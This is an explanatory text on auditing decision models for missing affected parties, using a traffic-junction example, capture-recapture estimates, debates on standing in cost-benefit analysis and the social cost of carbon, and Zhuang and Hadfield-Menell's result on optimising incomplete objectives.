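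Language models can produce a list of stakeholders in seconds. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest an application's uses, the people it might affect and the harms it might cause. In a test with 42 people who were developing their own applications, participants were better at identifying possible harms without help after using the tool. They also said that it encouraged them to focus on end-users and to think beyond immediate harms. Improvement at naming harms doesn't show that the lists of people were complete, and a focus on end-users could draw attention away from people who don't use the product.

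*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice missing information by giving them an original document and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is weak evidence of what current ones can do. But the task was easier than the auditor's, since the models could see the full original. It resembles comparing the independent list with the decision model's inventory, and an auditor who uses a language model for that comparison should check the result by hand.

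A language model's list is probably most useful late in the search, as the master list was for the students. By then the auditor has an independent list to add to, and can check each suggestion by tracing how the decision would reach that party. Asking the language model first could have the same effect as the four sample objectives, and limit the search to the kinds of people it named.

### Estimating how many parties are missing

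Suppose the auditor has listed 12 parties for the junction, and a colleague who hasn't seen that list has listed 10. Six parties are on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The size of the overlap gives some idea of how many they both missed.

Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

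$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists, $m$ is the number of parties on both, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. For the junction, this gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The colleague found 6 of the auditor's 12 parties, which is half. If the colleague also found half of all the parties there are, and found 10, there must be 20. The two lists contain 16, so about 4 are missing.

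This figure is rough because the numbers are small. If the auditor and the colleague had 5 parties in common, the estimate would be 24, with 17 found and 7 missing. With 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 15 found and 2 missing. A single disagreement over whether "people who live nearby" and "people whose bedrooms face the road" are the same party can change the estimate considerably. The auditor and the colleague should agree on how finely to divide the groups before they count the matches, preferably without checking how each choice would affect the estimate.

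A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that finding a party on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. People with similar backgrounds tend to notice and overlook the same things. Imagine that there are really 30 parties. Ten are obvious, and each person has an 80% chance of listing any one of them. The other 20 are easy to overlook, and each person has only a 20% chance. On average, each person will list 8 obvious parties and 4 of the others, making 12. They will have 6.4 obvious parties and 0.8 of the others in common, making 7.2. The formula then gives

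$$\frac{12 \times 12}{7.2} = 20$$

although the true number is 30. The two people worked separately and nobody copied, but the obvious parties filled up the overlap and made both lists look more complete than they were.

The problem is worse if neither person could have found some of the parties. Suppose the auditor and the colleague are both healthy adults who visited the junction by day. Neither thinks of the man who stopped crossing two years ago or of the people the traffic wakes at night. These parties aren't counted in any of the formula's numbers, so the estimate would be 20 whether there were two of them or fifty. When the two people share blind spots, the auditor should read the result as "probably at least 20".

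The problem is extreme when both lists come from the same language model. If each list has 12 parties and 11 are on both, the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 11, or about 13.1, and the two lists together already contain 13. This overlap shows only that the language model gives similar answers to the same question, but it makes the search look almost finished. Different language models may also miss the same parties, because much of their training text is the same.

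The estimate can also be too high. If the auditor looks for people on the road while the colleague looks for people in the buildings, their lists may share only 2 parties, and the formula gives 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. The overlap is small because of how they divided the work. Combining methods that fail in different ways, as advised earlier, helps find more parties but makes it harder to estimate how many remain. One solution is for each person to use all the methods independently. The estimate is then easier to interpret, and the final list still benefits from every method.

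### When to stop

With an estimated 4 parties missing, the auditor should carry on. The next step is to ask a third person, who hasn't seen either list, and compare the answer with the 16 parties already found. Suppose this person lists 10 parties. The auditor can use the formula again, with the combined list as the first list:

| Parties on the third list that were already known | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated number missing |
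|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 16 × 10 / 7 = 22.9 | 19 | About 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 16 × 10 / 9 = 17.8 | 17 | Fewer than 1 |

In the first case, the search has found three more parties but is no closer to finished, while in the second it is finding almost no new ones. A workable rule is to stop when the estimated number missing falls below one, provided the last person to make a list differed from the earlier ones in a way that matters to the decision. The threshold of one is a convention, and a city with more at stake might require the same result from two new people in a row.

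The condition about the last person matters more than the threshold, because the arithmetic can't account for parties that everyone consulted has missed. Before choosing that person, the auditor can write down what the previous people had in common. If all three drive to work, can see well and have never lived on a main road, another engineer from the same department will probably confirm the list whether or not it is complete. A blind resident or a night-shift nurse might quickly add several parties.

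Counting also gives every party equal weight, whether the one still missing is a delivery firm that loses a few minutes a week or a child who can no longer get to school alone. The auditor should therefore record the estimate next to the list, and note who made each list and how, so that later readers can see which kinds of people had no chance to contribute.

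## Deciding which missing parties should count

Even a complete list of affected parties wouldn't settle whose gains and losses the city should count. Suppose the search has turned up a man who owns an advertising screen beside the junction and can charge more when drivers spend longer in front of it. It has also turned up people in the next town, whose street fills with drivers avoiding the queue, and children not yet born who will grow up beside the road. Traffic counts and the owner's accounts can show that the signals affect these people, but no measurement can show whether the owner's extra income is a good reason to keep drivers waiting.

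It is safer to list every affected party first, and then decide for each one whether it should count. An analyst who does both at once may leave a party off the list because it "shouldn't count", so nobody else sees that there was a choice. The analyst may also assume that anyone affected must count, and enter the screen owner's income as a benefit of congestion.

### The debate about standing

Cost-benefit analysts call the moral question of who should count "standing", after the legal right to bring a case to court. A person has standing if the analysis counts their gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that economists had paid too little attention to this question. Their difficult cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

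They also distinguished four ways of having standing. People may take part in the decision, have their preferences counted, have their welfare counted if they can't express preferences, or have a representative they didn't choose. At the junction, a resident can speak at a public meeting, and bus passengers can say in a survey what they would pay to save a minute. A baby in a pram can do neither, but a doctor can estimate what the exhaust does to its lungs, and a councillor can argue on its behalf. Whittington and MacRae accepted that some of these problems have no solution, but wanted analysts to deal with them more explicitly.

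Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that the method's own value assumptions help to decide whose preferences have standing. The method usually counts a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Trumbull argued that the method is useful only as far as people generally accept its value assumptions as legitimate. Using those assumptions to decide standing keeps analysts from adding their personal views case by case, but it helps less when someone rejects the assumptions.

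In *Comment*, Zerbe (1991) treats standing and legal rights as the same issue, because an analyst can't measure a person's loss without knowing what that person was entitled to. Zerbe (2024), in *The assignment of rights under economic or legal uncertainty*, gives the example of a redwood forest that one party loves for its beauty and another wants for its timber. The nature lover would pay 200 to get the forest but would need 1,000 to give it up, while the timber company's figure is 500 either way. Either party would keep the forest if it owned it, because the other would not pay enough to buy it. The result of comparing gains and losses therefore depends on who has the legal right to the forest at the start.

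*Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into three questions, because most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague guidance. The "where" question is about the jurisdiction's boundary, such as whether a city's analysis stops at the city limits. The "who" question is about which people inside the boundary count, such as whether to include residents without legal papers. The "what" question is about preferences that may not deserve to count even when the person does, such as a craving for something harmfully addictive. *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis* (2018) adds a question about the period over which preferences count.

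### A thief and a foreigner

A thief's gains and a foreigner's losses are good test cases because the thief may have a bad claim to be counted despite being a citizen, and the foreigner may have a good claim despite being an outsider.

| Approach | A thief's gains | A foreigner's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Whittington and MacRae | A problem case, to treat explicitly | A problem case, to treat explicitly |
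| Trumbull | Don't count | Count |
| Zerbe | Don't count, unless the law itself is in question | Count only if the foreigner could go to court |
| Boardman and colleagues | Most naturally a "what" question | A "where" question |

Suppose a thief takes a bicycle worth $400 to its owner and $100 to the thief. The theft costs society $300 if the thief's gain counts and $400 if it doesn't. A secure rack that costs $350 and prevents only this theft is therefore worth buying only if the thief's gain is excluded.

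*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) describes how economists have disagreed about this question since Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. Becker regarded crime as one more activity that harms other people, so he subtracted the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone takes in murder or arson. Trumbull and Jeff Lewin argued that calling conduct criminal already judges it to have no social value. David Friedman replied that an analyst who first sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving has assumed the conclusion, because rules against the undeserving then automatically look efficient.

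Friedman's objection is strongest when the question is what the law should be. Miceli points to civil disobedience, in which people break a law because they think it unjust. If their gains count for nothing because the law forbids the act, the analysis can only confirm the law. Zerbe makes an exception for cases where the illegality is itself under review, but a worse problem remains because a test based on existing rights repeats any exclusions in the law. By his own account, when slavery is legal, the slaves' interest in freedom has no standing under such a test, and counting it would assume the answer to the point in dispute. He leaves the matter to ethics.

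A distinction from the legal economist Steven Shavell, which Miceli quotes, is more useful for ordinary offences. Shavell thought that society gives little value to enjoying a victim's suffering, but is more willing to count gains such as arriving on time. Suppose the city forbids crossing on red, and some pedestrians do it anyway because the wait is so long. On Shavell's distinction, the time they save could count alongside the danger, which would be impossible if every illegal gain were scored as zero.

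Suppose an American factory's smoke does damage worth 40 to Americans and 30 to Canadians, and a filter that would prevent it costs 50. The filter is worth buying only if the damage to Canadians counts, which brings the total to 70. Dobes reports in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries* that Zerbe's test leaves the Canadians out because they can't sue in an American court, while Trumbull's approach counts people regardless of borders. Whittington and MacRae replied to Trumbull that costs and benefits would then have no limit.

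One intermediate position counts Americans' concern for their neighbours. If Americans would pay 15 to spare the Canadians the smoke, an analysis limited to Americans can include that 15, and the filter passes by 55 to 50. The Canadians' own preferences still don't count, so they get the filter only because Americans care. Another approach that Dobes describes gives foreigners standing where a treaty covers the harm or there is an accepted ethical reason to count them.

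According to Johansson and de Rus (2015), in *On the Treatment of Foreigners and Foreign-Owned Firms in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, analysts in practice give foreigners a weight of zero by default. Their example is a container terminal at Algeciras in southern Spain, which would mostly help ships passing between continents. With invented numbers, if the terminal cost 100 and brought 80 to Spain and 50 to foreign shipping companies, Spain would reject it even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. The shipping companies could prevent this by paying higher fees. People harmed by smoke or noise don't have a fee they could withhold to influence the decision.

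Some analysts avoid deciding who should count because they lack the data to apply a decision. Australian state officials told Dobes and his colleagues that they would count the time saved by everyone using a new airport freeway, since they couldn't separate residents from visitors. They also said that their analyses ignored harm to other states. Someone from the next state would then count when driving on the freeway but not when breathing its fumes at home. Dobes recommends that analysts in federal countries count the whole nation by default, which would include the next town in the junction example.

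### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Because a ton emitted in Ohio warms the whole planet, the figure depends heavily on whose damage counts. In 2010 a working group of US agencies adopted four global values, $5, $21, $35 and $65 a ton in 2007 dollars. It also estimated the American share of the damage at 7% to 10% using one model, and at 23% based on the country's share of the world economy. Counting only Americans would therefore reduce the $21 value to between about $1.50 and $4.80.

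*Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2016) shows how leaving out people in other countries could change a decision. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on power plant emissions and estimated the climate benefits at $30 billion in 2030. Only $2.1 to $6.9 billion of that was domestic, less than the $7.3 billion cost of compliance. If climate were the only benefit, excluding foreigners would make the rule's costs exceed its benefits. But the EPA also claimed large health benefits from cleaner air, so the case for the rule didn't depend on counting benefits to foreigners.

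Gayer and Viscusi argued for starting from the domestic figure. American agencies normally count the population that bears a policy's cost, and the orders and laws behind their analyses refer to the American people. In 1991, a federal court rejected a Canadian mining company's challenge to the EPA's ban on asbestos products, ruling that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States. Government guidance from 2003 allowed agencies to report effects abroad, but separately. Gayer and Viscusi thought that giving full weight to foreigners' benefits while Americans bore all the costs broke with this practice.

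Gayer and Viscusi accepted two reasons for going above the domestic figure. If American cuts led other countries to cut their own emissions, Americans would benefit from that too. Americans might also care about floods in Venice or famine in Africa. But people usually spend more on themselves than on strangers, so Gayer and Viscusi thought that altruism justified giving benefits abroad only a fractional weight. The full global value is roughly 4 to 14 times the domestic one, and they saw no evidence that reciprocity was worth that much. They did not claim that the law forbade calculating a global value.

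The working group had defended the global value on the grounds that emissions do damage everywhere and no country can solve the problem alone. Suppose there are ten identical countries, a ton of carbon does $10 of damage in each, and avoiding a ton costs $30. A country that acts alone pays $30 to prevent $10 of damage to itself, so it will refuse if it counts only its own damage. But if all ten avoid a ton, each pays $30 and is spared $100 of damage. National self-interest therefore supports the global value only if using it leads other countries to act too, and Gayer and Viscusi disputed that it would.

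Defenders of the global value think using it does help persuade other countries to cooperate. Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz argue that a country that counts only its own damage invites others to do the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* adds that climate damage abroad may affect the welfare of people in the United States, so the domestic share may be larger than the damage within U.S. borders. Both arguments are still about what is good for Americans. Someone who believes that a flooded house in Bangladesh matters as much as one in Louisiana has a reason to use the global value even if no other country responds.

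American policy has moved between these positions. From 2017 the first Trump administration counted only domestic damage, and its estimates fell to roughly $1 to $7 a ton, partly because it also gave less weight to future damage. The Biden administration went back to counting global damage, and the EPA later adopted a value of $190. That increase came mainly from newer damage estimates and a lower discount rate, so comparing $190 with $7 overstates the effect of counting damage abroad.

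In May 2025 the government largely abandoned the calculation. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where their governing laws plainly require it. Argus Media reported that the White House expected such cases to be "few to none". In those cases, agencies should consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it (World Resources Institute, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

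This goes further than Gayer and Viscusi's proposal, which would still have counted the damage to Americans. Most federal analyses now leave out farmers whose crops fail in the heat, whether they live in Kansas or Kenya. An auditor who treated the change as a dispute about foreigners would overlook the Americans it leaves out.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

A related idea in political philosophy, the all-affected principle, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle explains what seems wrong when a town puts its rubbish dump on the edge of a neighbouring town without asking anybody there. This is a stronger requirement than standing in cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst can count people's losses without giving them a vote.

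Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. Suppose someone proposes to relieve the junction by building a road through a village. The villagers are affected if the city builds the road, but seem not to be if it keeps the old layout. The city can't wait for the result before deciding whether to invite them, because their votes might change it. Including everyone the available options could affect partly solves the problem, but somebody had to choose those options, and the villagers might have kept the road off the agenda. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda could affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly every decision.

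Goodin accepted much of this conclusion, but others reject the principle because of it, since no city could consult the whole world about its traffic lights. Being affected may also be too weak a reason to give someone a say. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, but it would be absurd to let the five of them vote on it. Some philosophers therefore prefer to give a say to the people a decision binds, such as those who must obey a law. This is easier to apply, but it would exclude the Canadians downwind of the factory. Others keep the principle but give people influence in proportion to their stake in the decision, so a resident beside the junction would have much more influence than someone who drives through once a year.

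The circle is less of a problem for an auditor checking a model with fixed options, who can compare plan L with plan S and list the people for whom the difference matters. But Goodin's argument still applies to the choice of options. If the city has ruled out a footbridge, people who would have used it could drop out of the analysis because they lose nothing under either plan. Yet ruling out the footbridge may have affected them more than the choice between the plans.

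Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, make a different criticism of the word "affected". Value sensitive design asks designers to value the perspectives of direct and indirect stakeholders. Ajmani and colleagues test its definitions of these groups on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a private prison earns more if the software overstates the risk and courts jail more people, so the owner counts as an indirect stakeholder. Ajmani and colleagues consider this absurd and conclude that the definition is too broad.

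They also argue that the definition is too narrow. Suppose the people of Earth have properly elected a legislator who lives on a planet light-years away and has no personal interest in what happens here. The software can't affect this legislator, so the definition gives designers no reason to ask for the legislator's views, even though voters chose the legislator to decide such matters. The example uses an alien because real legislators are usually affected in some way, for instance since unhappy constituents may vote them out.

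Ajmani and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to the person. They conclude that it owes the prison owner nothing beyond what it owes everybody, but that it does have an obligation to the elected legislator. However, they assume the conclusion about the prison owner, which is what someone who disagreed would dispute. They also don't explain why being elected by voters means the legislator is owed an obligation.

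The two cases are still useful because they separate ideas that the word "stakeholder" combines. The alien has authority over the decision but nothing to lose from it, while the prison owner could lose something but may have no good claim to be heard. A defendant's young child may have a strong claim to have its losses counted but no useful opinion about software. An auditor can avoid much confusion by recording separately whether a party has a say and whether its losses count.

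### Rules made by the people they serve

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) explains why theories of justice repeatedly leave out the same groups. Social-contract theories imagine people agreeing on society's basic rules because each expects to gain, and usually assume that these people are free, independent and roughly equal in power and ability. Nussbaum argued that this treats who designs the rules and whom the rules are for as a single question. If the two groups are the same, anyone who couldn't take part in the bargaining isn't fully protected by the rules.

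She applied this to three groups. People with severe disabilities may need more care than they can repay, so a bargain for mutual advantage offers little reason to include them as equals. Foreigners are missing because the theories first set up a contract within one country and then let countries deal with each other. Animals can't make contracts. The theories can add duties toward these groups later, but only after the contractors have settled the basic rules.

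Nussbaum instead asked what each individual needs for a life with dignity, including health, movement and relationships. People who can design rules would then also design them for those who can't. Defenders of the contract tradition reply that its imagined negotiators can act as trustees for others, and that a theory of basic institutions was never meant to cover all of morality. Somebody must also decide what belongs on Nussbaum's list of needs, so her approach doesn't remove the problem of power.

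Rules about standing can combine the same two questions. Gayer and Viscusi propose counting only the benefits to people who pay for a policy, which makes the policy by definition for those people. There may be good reasons for this rule, since taxpayers could withdraw their support from a government that spent their money on everyone else. But the rule isn't evidence that people who couldn't pay have no claim. The same is true of the court test, which gives standing to people who can already use the courts.

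### Future people and animals

In most economic models, the effects on future people are weighted by the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces a cost or benefit for each year of delay. At 3% a year, damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $52 today, and at 5% as less than $8. The US working group's first three values, $5, $21 and $35, differed because the group used rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%. A choice that looks technical can therefore determine whether effects on people a century from now change the result much.

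If people in a hundred years are much richer, losing $1,000 may hurt them less than it would hurt us. Discounting the loss for that reason is compatible with counting their welfare equally. The moral dispute is about giving their welfare less weight simply because they live later. The economist Nicholas Stern thought this was indefensible and allowed a rate of only 0.1% a year, to cover the chance that humanity dies out. At that rate alone, a $1,000 loss in a hundred years would count as about $905 today. Gayer and Viscusi compare Stern's approach with counting foreigners equally, and say that both depart from a proper focus on benefits to current citizens. A critic could accept the comparison but conclude instead that living far away or in the future doesn't weaken a person's claim.

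Counting future people is also difficult because large policies change who is born. A different energy policy leads to different jobs and journeys, so people meet different partners and have different children. Someone born in 2100 might never have existed under the other policy, which makes it hard to describe that policy as better or worse for them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which adds to the difficulty. Most people would pay a great deal to exist, so nearly every option seems to bring enormous benefits to the people it creates. Analysts can instead compare how well off people will be under each option, whoever they are, but this doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes.

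Animals have no money, so an analysis based on willingness to pay can include them only through people who care about them. If shoppers would pay an extra dollar for eggs from hens with more space, the dollar measures the shoppers' concern, and the hens would no longer count if the shoppers stopped caring. Giving animals standing means estimating how their own lives go. This corresponds to the third of Whittington and MacRae's four ways, which is to count the welfare of those who can't express preferences.

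Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden added the welfare of farm animals to a model of the economy and the climate. The model counted both the effect of farming on the animals and the harm its emissions do to people, many of them in the future. They found that animal farming does a lot of harm to others, most of it to the animals and much less through climate damage. An analysis that counted only people would have missed most of the harm.

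The result depends on judging that the animals' lives are, on the whole, worse than not existing. Suppose a tax leads farmers to raise 1,000 fewer chickens, costs shoppers $500 and prevents $100 of climate damage. If the chickens aren't counted, the tax has a net cost of $400. If each chicken's life counts as −$1, avoiding 1,000 of them gives the tax a net benefit of $600. If each life counts as +$1, the net cost rises to $1,400. Kuruc and McFadden defended their assumption but accepted that nobody can test it directly. Counting animals therefore doesn't by itself favour fewer farms, and an analyst who includes them still has to show what their lives are like.

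### What an auditor can require

An auditor can't settle these disputes, and shouldn't pretend to. But the auditor can insist that nobody settles them by accident. For each party that the analysis excludes or gives less weight, the published results should state the exclusion, the reason for it and the person or body that decided it. For the junction, the record might look like this:

| Party | Decision | Reason | Who decided |
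|---|---|---|---|
| People in the next town | Count in full | The effects stay within one country, and national taxes help pay for both towns' roads | City council |
| Owner of the advertising screen | Exclude the extra income | It depends on keeping other people waiting | Council's transport committee |
| Children not yet born | Count harm to health during the life of the signals | They will breathe the same air as children living there now | City council |
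| Birds nesting beside the road | Exclude | The council has no agreed way to compare their losses with people's | City council |

The reason for excluding a party has to be one that somebody could dispute. "Outside the scope of the model" only repeats the exclusion. "No data" means that information is missing, so the auditor should ask for a measurement or estimate instead of accepting it as a moral judgement. The entry for the birds is weak but honest, and a conservation group could answer it by proposing a method.

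Naming the decision-maker matters because analysts often make these choices while appearing only to calculate. A traffic engineer may know how long the queue will be, but has no special authority to decide that the next town doesn't matter. If elected councillors make that decision, their residents can question them. People in the next town can't vote for those councillors, so the auditor should also check whether anyone has told them about the exclusion and how to object.

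The White House memo of 2025 meets part of this standard. It states the exclusion and gives reasons, including the claims that the social cost of carbon has a poor scientific basis and no foundation in legislation. Jeffrey Clark, the acting regulatory chief, wrote the memo, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). Stating an exclusion doesn't justify it, and critics dispute both claims. But they can see the reasons and who gave them, which would have been much harder if an agency had entered zero for climate damage without saying so.

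The auditor can also check that a rule about standing applies to both gains and losses. Gayer and Viscusi apply this test to the global view, arguing that anyone who counts benefits abroad should also count costs there. The same test applies to narrower views. Suppose the city decides to leave out the next town after all, and 300 of the 1,200 vehicles an hour belong to people who live there. The city would then have to remove those drivers' delays from the total along with their neighbours' noise. If it removes only the noise, it is selecting by type of effect rather than by residence.

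If the parties still disagree about whether a group should count, the auditor can report the results with and without it, or give the weight on the group's interests at which the preferred plan would change. If plan S ranks first whether or not the neighboring town counts, the council can choose that plan without settling what it owes to people outside its boundary.

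## Testing whether the omission changes the decision

Even if the council agrees that pedestrians should count, counting them may not change which plan is best. Plan L ranks first in the city's model because it saves vehicles 2 hours of delay in every hour, and there may be too few pedestrians to outweigh that. The auditor can find out by checking the sign of the missing effect, bounding its size, calculating a break-even weight or re-running the whole model. Each test takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to stop as soon as one gives a clear answer.

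### From the sign of the effect to a full re-run

The easiest test is to work out which option each missing party would prefer. Bus passengers, residents beside the junction and people on the diverted route would probably all prefer plan L, because it leaves fewer vehicles queuing, so adding them would only increase plan L's lead. Pedestrians would prefer plan S, so the auditor only has to measure their loss under plan L at first. If that loss reverses the ranking, the auditor also has to measure the other parties' losses under plan S, because those could put plan L back in the lead.

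A bound uses the largest possible effect. Nobody waits more than 110 seconds under plan L, so plan S can't save any pedestrian more than that. Plan S delays vehicles by a total of 2 hours, or 7,200 seconds, and 7,200 / 110 is about 65. If 65 or fewer pedestrians cross in an hour, their waiting time can't outweigh the vehicles' delay, as long as a second counts the same for both. This bound might be enough for a rural bypass, but in a city centre the auditor needs a better estimate.

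Suppose that pedestrians arrive at random and obey the signals. In a cycle of *C* seconds with a crossing phase of *g* seconds, the share of people who arrive when they can't cross is (*C* − *g*)/*C*, and those people wait (*C* − *g*)/2 seconds on average. The mean wait for all pedestrians is therefore

$$\frac{C-g}{C} \times \frac{C-g}{2} = \frac{(C-g)^2}{2C}$$

With a 10-second crossing phase and 600 pedestrians an hour, the results are:

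| | Plan L | Plan S | Change from L to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait per pedestrian | 50.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds | −29.6 seconds |
| Total wait for pedestrians in an hour | 8.40 hours | 3.47 hours | −4.93 hours |
| Total delay to vehicles in an hour | 10 hours | 12 hours | +2 hours |

If an hour counts the same for a pedestrian as for a vehicle, plan S wins by 15.47 hours to 18.40. The council may not accept equal weights, so the auditor also calculates the break-even weight, which is the vehicles' loss divided by the pedestrians' gain:

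$$w^* = \frac{2}{4.93} = 0.41$$

Plan S is better if an hour of a pedestrian's time is worth more than 0.41 hours of vehicle time. The council only has to agree on whether the value is above or below 0.41, not on an exact figure. To defend plan L on these numbers, a councillor would have to argue that a pedestrian's time is worth less than half as much as a driver's.

The auditor can use the same method without a pedestrian count. Each pedestrian saves 29.6 seconds on average under plan S, so with equal weights the ranking reverses at 7,200 / 29.6, or about 243 pedestrians an hour. That is about 40 in ten minutes, which someone could check by counting at the junction.

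The formula assumes that people who arrive partway through the crossing phase set off at once, although crossing takes the full 10 seconds. If they all waited for the next phase instead, the mean waits would be about 60 and 30 seconds and the threshold would be 240, so this simplification hardly matters. Counting vehicles instead of people matters more. If the 1,200 vehicles carry 1,800 people, plan S delays them by a total of 3 hours instead of 2, which raises the break-even weight to 0.61 and the threshold to about 365 pedestrians. An auditor who adds the missing pedestrians but still counts each bus as one vehicle would make plan S look better than it is.

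All these calculations assume that adding pedestrians leaves the vehicles' delays unchanged. That may be false if pedestrians tired of waiting cross against the signal and force drivers to brake, or if drivers change route to avoid longer queues. The auditor then needs a full re-run, with the missing party in the model's rules as well as its objective function. A re-run can also show that a third plan, such as a 50-second cycle, is better than both L and S. But it takes data, time and new assumptions about how people behave, so it isn't worth doing if a ten-minute count would settle the question.

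### A person stranded in the road

In the waiting-time calculation, a slow walker saves 29.6 seconds under plan S, like every other pedestrian, so including her makes plan S look slightly better. But at 0.8 metres per second, under either plan, she is still 4 metres from safety when the crossing phase ends. Because the danger per crossing is the same, no weight given to it would change how the plans rank. An auditor who ran only a break-even test could conclude that leaving out the danger made no difference.

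The city could express the danger to slow walkers as minutes of vehicle delay and compare the present crossing phase with a longer one. Suppose the present phase strands 20 slow walkers an hour and the city counts each stranding as 5 minutes of vehicle delay. A longer phase is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 100 minutes of total vehicle delay an hour. On a busier road it would add more than that, so by the same calculation the city would keep the present phase and leave slow walkers stranded in front of more traffic.

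A constraint rules this out by rejecting any plan that doesn't give a slow walker time to cross, however much time the plan saves drivers. For this walker, the phase must last at least 15 seconds. The city must still choose how slow a walker to allow for, since a person who walks at 0.5 metres per second needs 24 seconds. It makes that choice openly, and heavy traffic doesn't change it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that prioritizes a system's assigned task and reduces side effects only within a set amount of slack. At the junction, this could mean helping pedestrians as long as vehicle delay rises by no more than 10%. They consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harms because it puts the task first.

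The constraint also affects the comparison between the plans. With a 15-second phase, the mean wait is 45.9 seconds under plan L and 16.9 seconds under plan S, so plan S saves 600 pedestrians 4.84 hours. But the extra 5 seconds take up a twelfth of the cycle under plan S and only a twenty-fourth under plan L, so plan S would probably add more than the original 2 hours of vehicle delay. The auditor needs a re-run to find out how much more. With equal weights, plan S would remain better as long as the vehicle delay it added was below 4.84 hours.

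### Why harder optimisation makes an omission worse

The city might let software search every possible cycle length instead of comparing two plans. A 180-second cycle would make pedestrians wait 80.3 seconds on average. If that cycle saved one minute in total across all vehicles, software that counted only vehicles would choose it over plan L. The more options a model can search, the more likely it is to find one that helps the parties it counts a little by taking a lot from the parties it omits.

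Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the true value rises whenever any attribute improves, and the robot's objective rises whenever any attribute it includes improves;
- all the attributes draw on limited resources, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another;
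- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the robot keeps improving its objective as far as the resources allow.

They first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to an omitted attribute could have improved one that the objective includes.

Suppose a town splits $10 million between two neighbourhoods, spending *x* million on the north and *y* million on the south, so *x* + *y* = 10. The true value of the spending is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra million spent on a neighbourhood does less good than the one before. The town's model includes only the north, so it scores each budget by √*x*.

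| North, *x* | South, *y* | Model's score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the town starts with 2 million for the north and 8 million for the south, following the model helps at first. The true value rises to 4.47 at an equal split, then falls to 3.16, the lowest of any possible budget. Moving the last million adds 0.16 to the model's score but lowers the south's benefit by 1. A town that stopped early might think the model worked well, because the model's score and the true value had both risen.

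The loss in this example is limited because spending can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result shows that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, for any level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than that. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete objective will then eventually push the true value below any given level. Diminishing returns like those in the example help to meet the first condition.

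The attributes in the proof are things one person cares about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining different people's preferences to later work. The first result still applies to omitted parties if the true value is a sum of their interests and they compete for the same resources. It doesn't apply if their interests coincide, as they might if the omitted people breathe the same cleaner air.

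The omission can also do little or no damage. If the law guarantees the south at least 4, the model's choice is 6 for the north and 4 for the south, which has a true value of 4.45, almost the best possible. If each million does the same good wherever it goes, every split is worth 10, so the omission doesn't reduce the town's total, even though the south gets nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but there are many omitted attributes to protect, and some are unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly, which works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only a little between revisions. A town that reviewed its budget every year could switch its support to the south before the north had taken everything.

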